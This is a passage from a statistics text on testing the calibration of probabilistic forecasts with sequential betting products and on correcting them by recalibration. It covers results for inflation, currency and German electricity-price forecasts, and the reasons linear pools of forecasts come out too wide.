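In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the beta version to monthly forecasts of annual inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They re-estimated nine models every month and evaluated 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area, all ending in April 2025. Their threshold was 100, which corresponds to the 1% level. The table shows the highest product that each of six models reached for the one-month forecasts, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value for the full sample in brackets.

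| Model | United States | Euro area | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression in changes | 18,200 (0.26) | 200 (0.52) | 1.4 (0.11) |
| No change from the latest value | 1,870 (0.16) | 1,210 (0.66) | 2.1 (0.20) |
| Average of the last 20 months | 2 × 10^34 (0.00) | 3 × 10^7 (0.15) | 3 × 10^9 (0.02) |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 6 × 10^30 (0.31) | 5 × 10^29 (0.16) | 20,000 (0.97) |
| Dynamic factor model | 97,000 (0.10) | 2 × 10^7 (0.82) | 1.4 (0.06) |
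| Random forest | 5 × 10^14 (0.00) | 113 (0.00) | 1 × 10^7 (0.00) |

A vector autoregression forecasts each of several series from the past values of all of them, and the Bayesian version in the table uses a normal-Wishart prior to limit overfitting. A dynamic factor model summarises many series in a few common factors. The random forest combines many decision trees into a forecast distribution.

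The product passed 100 in 15 of the 18 cases, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected at the 1% level in only four. The products also show when the evidence against the models arose. For the American vector autoregressions, it came mainly from the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when their forecasts were too narrow. The euro area vector autoregressions failed during the inflation surge of 2021–2022. For forecasts three months ahead, the product for the version in the table crossed its threshold by mid-2021. The product for the euro area factor model stayed near 1 for most of the sample and rose sharply from late 2022.

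The American factor model is another example of how a falling product can be misleading. Its forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, which raised the product to nearly 100,000. They became too narrow in the early 2000s, but the product fell because the betting density still had a hump, which is suited to forecasts that are too wide.

At longer horizons, the results varied more. For the euro area vector autoregressions, the products reached up to 10^79 six months ahead. In Switzerland, the autoregression, the no-change forecast and the factor model did not come close to rejection at any horizon. The random forest for the United States, whose one-month forecasts were too wide, showed no sign of miscalibration at 12 months and had a much lower CRPS than the autoregression, 0.62 compared with 1.01. The tests have less power at these horizons. For 12-month forecasts in the euro area, each of the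 12 subsequences contains only about 14 values from which to learn a density.

Grob and colleagues conclude that the simplest models were surprisingly well calibrated. These models were better calibrated than the vector autoregressions, but by the paper's own threshold, the one-month autoregression and no-change forecasts failed in both the United States and the euro area.

The comparison with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also overstates the benefit of sequential testing, because a fixed-sample test with more weight on the tails might have rejected the vector autoregressions too. At longer horizons, overlapping forecasts make the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values unreliable.

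A product as large as 10^30 is overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were wrong, but it does not show that they were wrong most of the time. A beta density can be unbounded near 0 and 1, so a few extreme outcomes can account for most of the product. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) density, one outcome seven standard deviations below the mean of a normal forecast multiplies the product by about 280,000.

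### Correcting a forecast with its PIT distribution

Diebold and colleagues suggested in the late 1990s that forecasters could use the distribution of the PIT values to improve their forecasts. Let Π_t be the true distribution function of u_t given the past. The first section showed that Π_t(u) = G_t(F_t⁻¹(u)). Setting u = F_t(y) gives

Π_t(F_t(y)) = G_t(F_t⁻¹(F_t(y))) = G_t(y).

Applying Π_t to the forecast CDF therefore gives the correct distribution. If the forecast is N(0, 1) and the true distribution is N(0, 4), then Π_t(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/2), and the corrected forecast Π_t(Φ(y)) equals Φ(y/2), the CDF of N(0, 4).

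In practice nobody knows Π_t, and knowing it would amount to knowing G_t. The analyst can estimate only a pooled version, H, from earlier PIT values. If 21% of them fell below 0.05, the corrected forecast gives a probability of 21% to outcomes below the original forecast's 5% quantile. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, give a short proof that this makes the PIT values uniform when H is known and strictly increasing:

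P(H(u_t) ≤ a) = P(u_t ≤ H⁻¹(a)) = a.

The proof concerns all forecasts together, so it guarantees a flat histogram but not a correct distribution in any given period.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon popularized this method in machine learning in 2018. They estimate H by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function closest to the observed frequencies. Their approach requires no assumption about the shape of the error and works with any model that gives a distribution function.

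If the map H has slope q, the corrected density is f_t(y) q(F_t(y)), so recalibration changes the log score by log q(u_t), which is the logarithm of what a bet on q would pay in the betting tests. For one-step forecasts, a product of 20 therefore means that recalibrating with the learned densities would have raised the total log score by log 20, or 3.0. At Schwerin the product fell after late 2011, so the same correction would have helped until then and made the forecasts worse afterwards.

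### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are too wide

Many institutions average forecast distributions from several models, and statisticians call the result a linear pool. Hora showed in 2004 that a linear pool of calibrated distributions is not calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting later proved that, under suitable conditions, the pool is too wide.

Suppose the outcome is Y = A + B + e, where A, B and e are independent and standard normal. One forecaster sees A and issues N(A, 2), while another sees B and issues N(B, 2). Each forecast is correct given what the forecaster knows. The average of the two predictive distributions has mean (A + B)/2. Its variance is 2.5 on average, which is the forecasters' own variance of 2 plus 0.5 for the disagreement between their means. But the error of the averaged mean is (A + B)/2 + e, which has a variance of only 1.5.

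For any weights, the expected squared error of the averaged mean equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the disagreement, because the individual errors partly offset each other. The pool's variance adds the disagreement to that average instead of subtracting it, so it is too large by twice the disagreement. The problem is therefore worst when the forecasters know different things, which is when combining them is most useful.

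Ranjan and Gneiting corrected the pool by passing it through a beta distribution function. Like isotonic regression, this applies the same correction in every period.

### Maps that change over time

Wu and Griffin let the correction vary over time, using either a two-parameter beta distribution function or a flexible spline, which has 13 parameters in their applications. After each outcome, a filter moves the parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. Because the best speed of adjustment is unknown, they run five filters at different speeds and give more weight to those that have recently done well. Another version adds a small neural network that adjusts the correction to the shape of the current forecast, such as its width and skewness, before the outcome is known.

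Recalibration can raise the expected log score by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from uniformity. Recalibrating a nearly calibrated forecast can therefore improve it only slightly, and error in the estimated recalibration map can easily make it worse.

In simulations of seven kinds of miscalibration, a fixed map, re-estimated from all past PIT values, beat the filters in six. The exception was a design where the pool alternated between too wide and too narrow. These errors nearly cancelled over the sample, so the fixed map made almost no correction. When the pool became too wide, the network improved the log score by about 0.2 in the first period, while the filters gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods.

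Wu and Griffin then combined 32 models of monthly returns on nine currencies against the US dollar, from 1990 to 2020. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the nine pools. No correction significantly improved any pool's log score, and some significantly worsened the score. Combining the models by Bayesian predictive synthesis instead gave forecasts that were probably too wide, with 90% intervals that contained up to 96% of outcomes. For the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, the time-varying beta maps significantly improved the log score of these forecasts, by up to 0.05 per month.

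The second application combined four models of quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014. The pool tended to forecast inflation too high and failed three of four uniformity tests. After recalibration with any of the six methods, it passed all four, but the log score changed little. It rose by 0.032 per quarter with the fixed beta map and fell by 0.045 with the fixed spline, and neither change was significant. The time-varying maps significantly improved the 90% and 95% prediction intervals. The Ljung–Box test still showed autocorrelation in the PIT values after every correction.

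Recalibration can also add serial dependence to the PIT values. Each update of a time-varying map uses recent PIT values, so errors in the map carry over from one period to the next. In one simulation, the uncorrected pool passed the Ljung–Box test in about 7 of 12 settings on average, while the pool with time-varying beta maps passed in none.

### Recalibrating within ranges of outcomes

A histogram can also be flat when the forecasts are wrong for the outcomes that matter most, such as very high or very low prices. Wessel and Allen divide the possible outcomes into ranges and correct the forecast separately in each. For each range, they take the part of the forecast distribution inside it, rescale that part to total probability 1, and recalibrate it using only past outcomes that fell in the range. They then adjust the probabilities of the ranges to match how often outcomes fell in each,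 and join the parts into one distribution.

They tested the method on a neural network's day-ahead forecasts of German electricity prices in 2019 and 2020. Prices can fall below zero when supply exceeds demand, and did so in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. Each week, they re-estimated the correction from the previous 182 days. Calibration error in the table is the sum of squared gaps between the observed and uniform distribution functions at ten points.

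| Forecast | Error, all prices | Error, negative prices | CRPS (euros per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 2.67 |
| Recalibration by range | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 2.70 |

The original forecasts were well calibrated overall but overstated how extreme negative prices would be. Ordinary recalibration left this error in place because negative prices are too rare to affect the pooled histogram much. Recalibration by range removed most of it but made the CRPS 2% worse. Wessel and Allen consider this a reasonable trade-off for someone who needs reliable forecasts of negative prices. A user who cares about average accuracy would do better with the original forecasts.

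### Whether recalibration repairs the model

Recalibrating with a pooled map fully corrects a one-step forecast only when the PIT value has the same distribution whatever happened before. A GARCH model with the right variance but the wrong noise distribution meets this condition because its PIT values depend only on the noise. The pooled map therefore equals Π_t in every period, and recalibration replaces the assumed noise distribution with the actual one.

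Recalibration cannot correct for dynamics that the model omits. In the running example, the PIT values of the forecast N(0, 4/3) are already uniform, so the recalibration map changes nothing. If the analyst had forecast N(0, 1), the map would widen it to N(0, 4/3), but the average divergence from the truth would fall only from 0.167 to 0.144, because most of the error comes from ignoring the previous observation. A map that also depends on that observation could remove the rest, but estimating it amounts to modeling the omitted dynamics.

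A flat histogram after recalibration is therefore no evidence that the model is right, especially on the data used to estimate the map. PIT values from later data are more informative, and the analyst should test them for dependence as well as uniformity. The autocorrelation that remained in Wu and Griffin's inflation forecasts is a sign that recalibration did not fully correct them.

Recalibrating one-step forecasts, even perfectly, does not change the model's equations or parameter estimates. Each forecast horizon needs its own recalibration map, and correcting the horizons separately does not give the right joint distribution for the whole path. A central bank that wants the probability that inflation will stay above target for four quarters in a row therefore still needs a model with the right dynamics.
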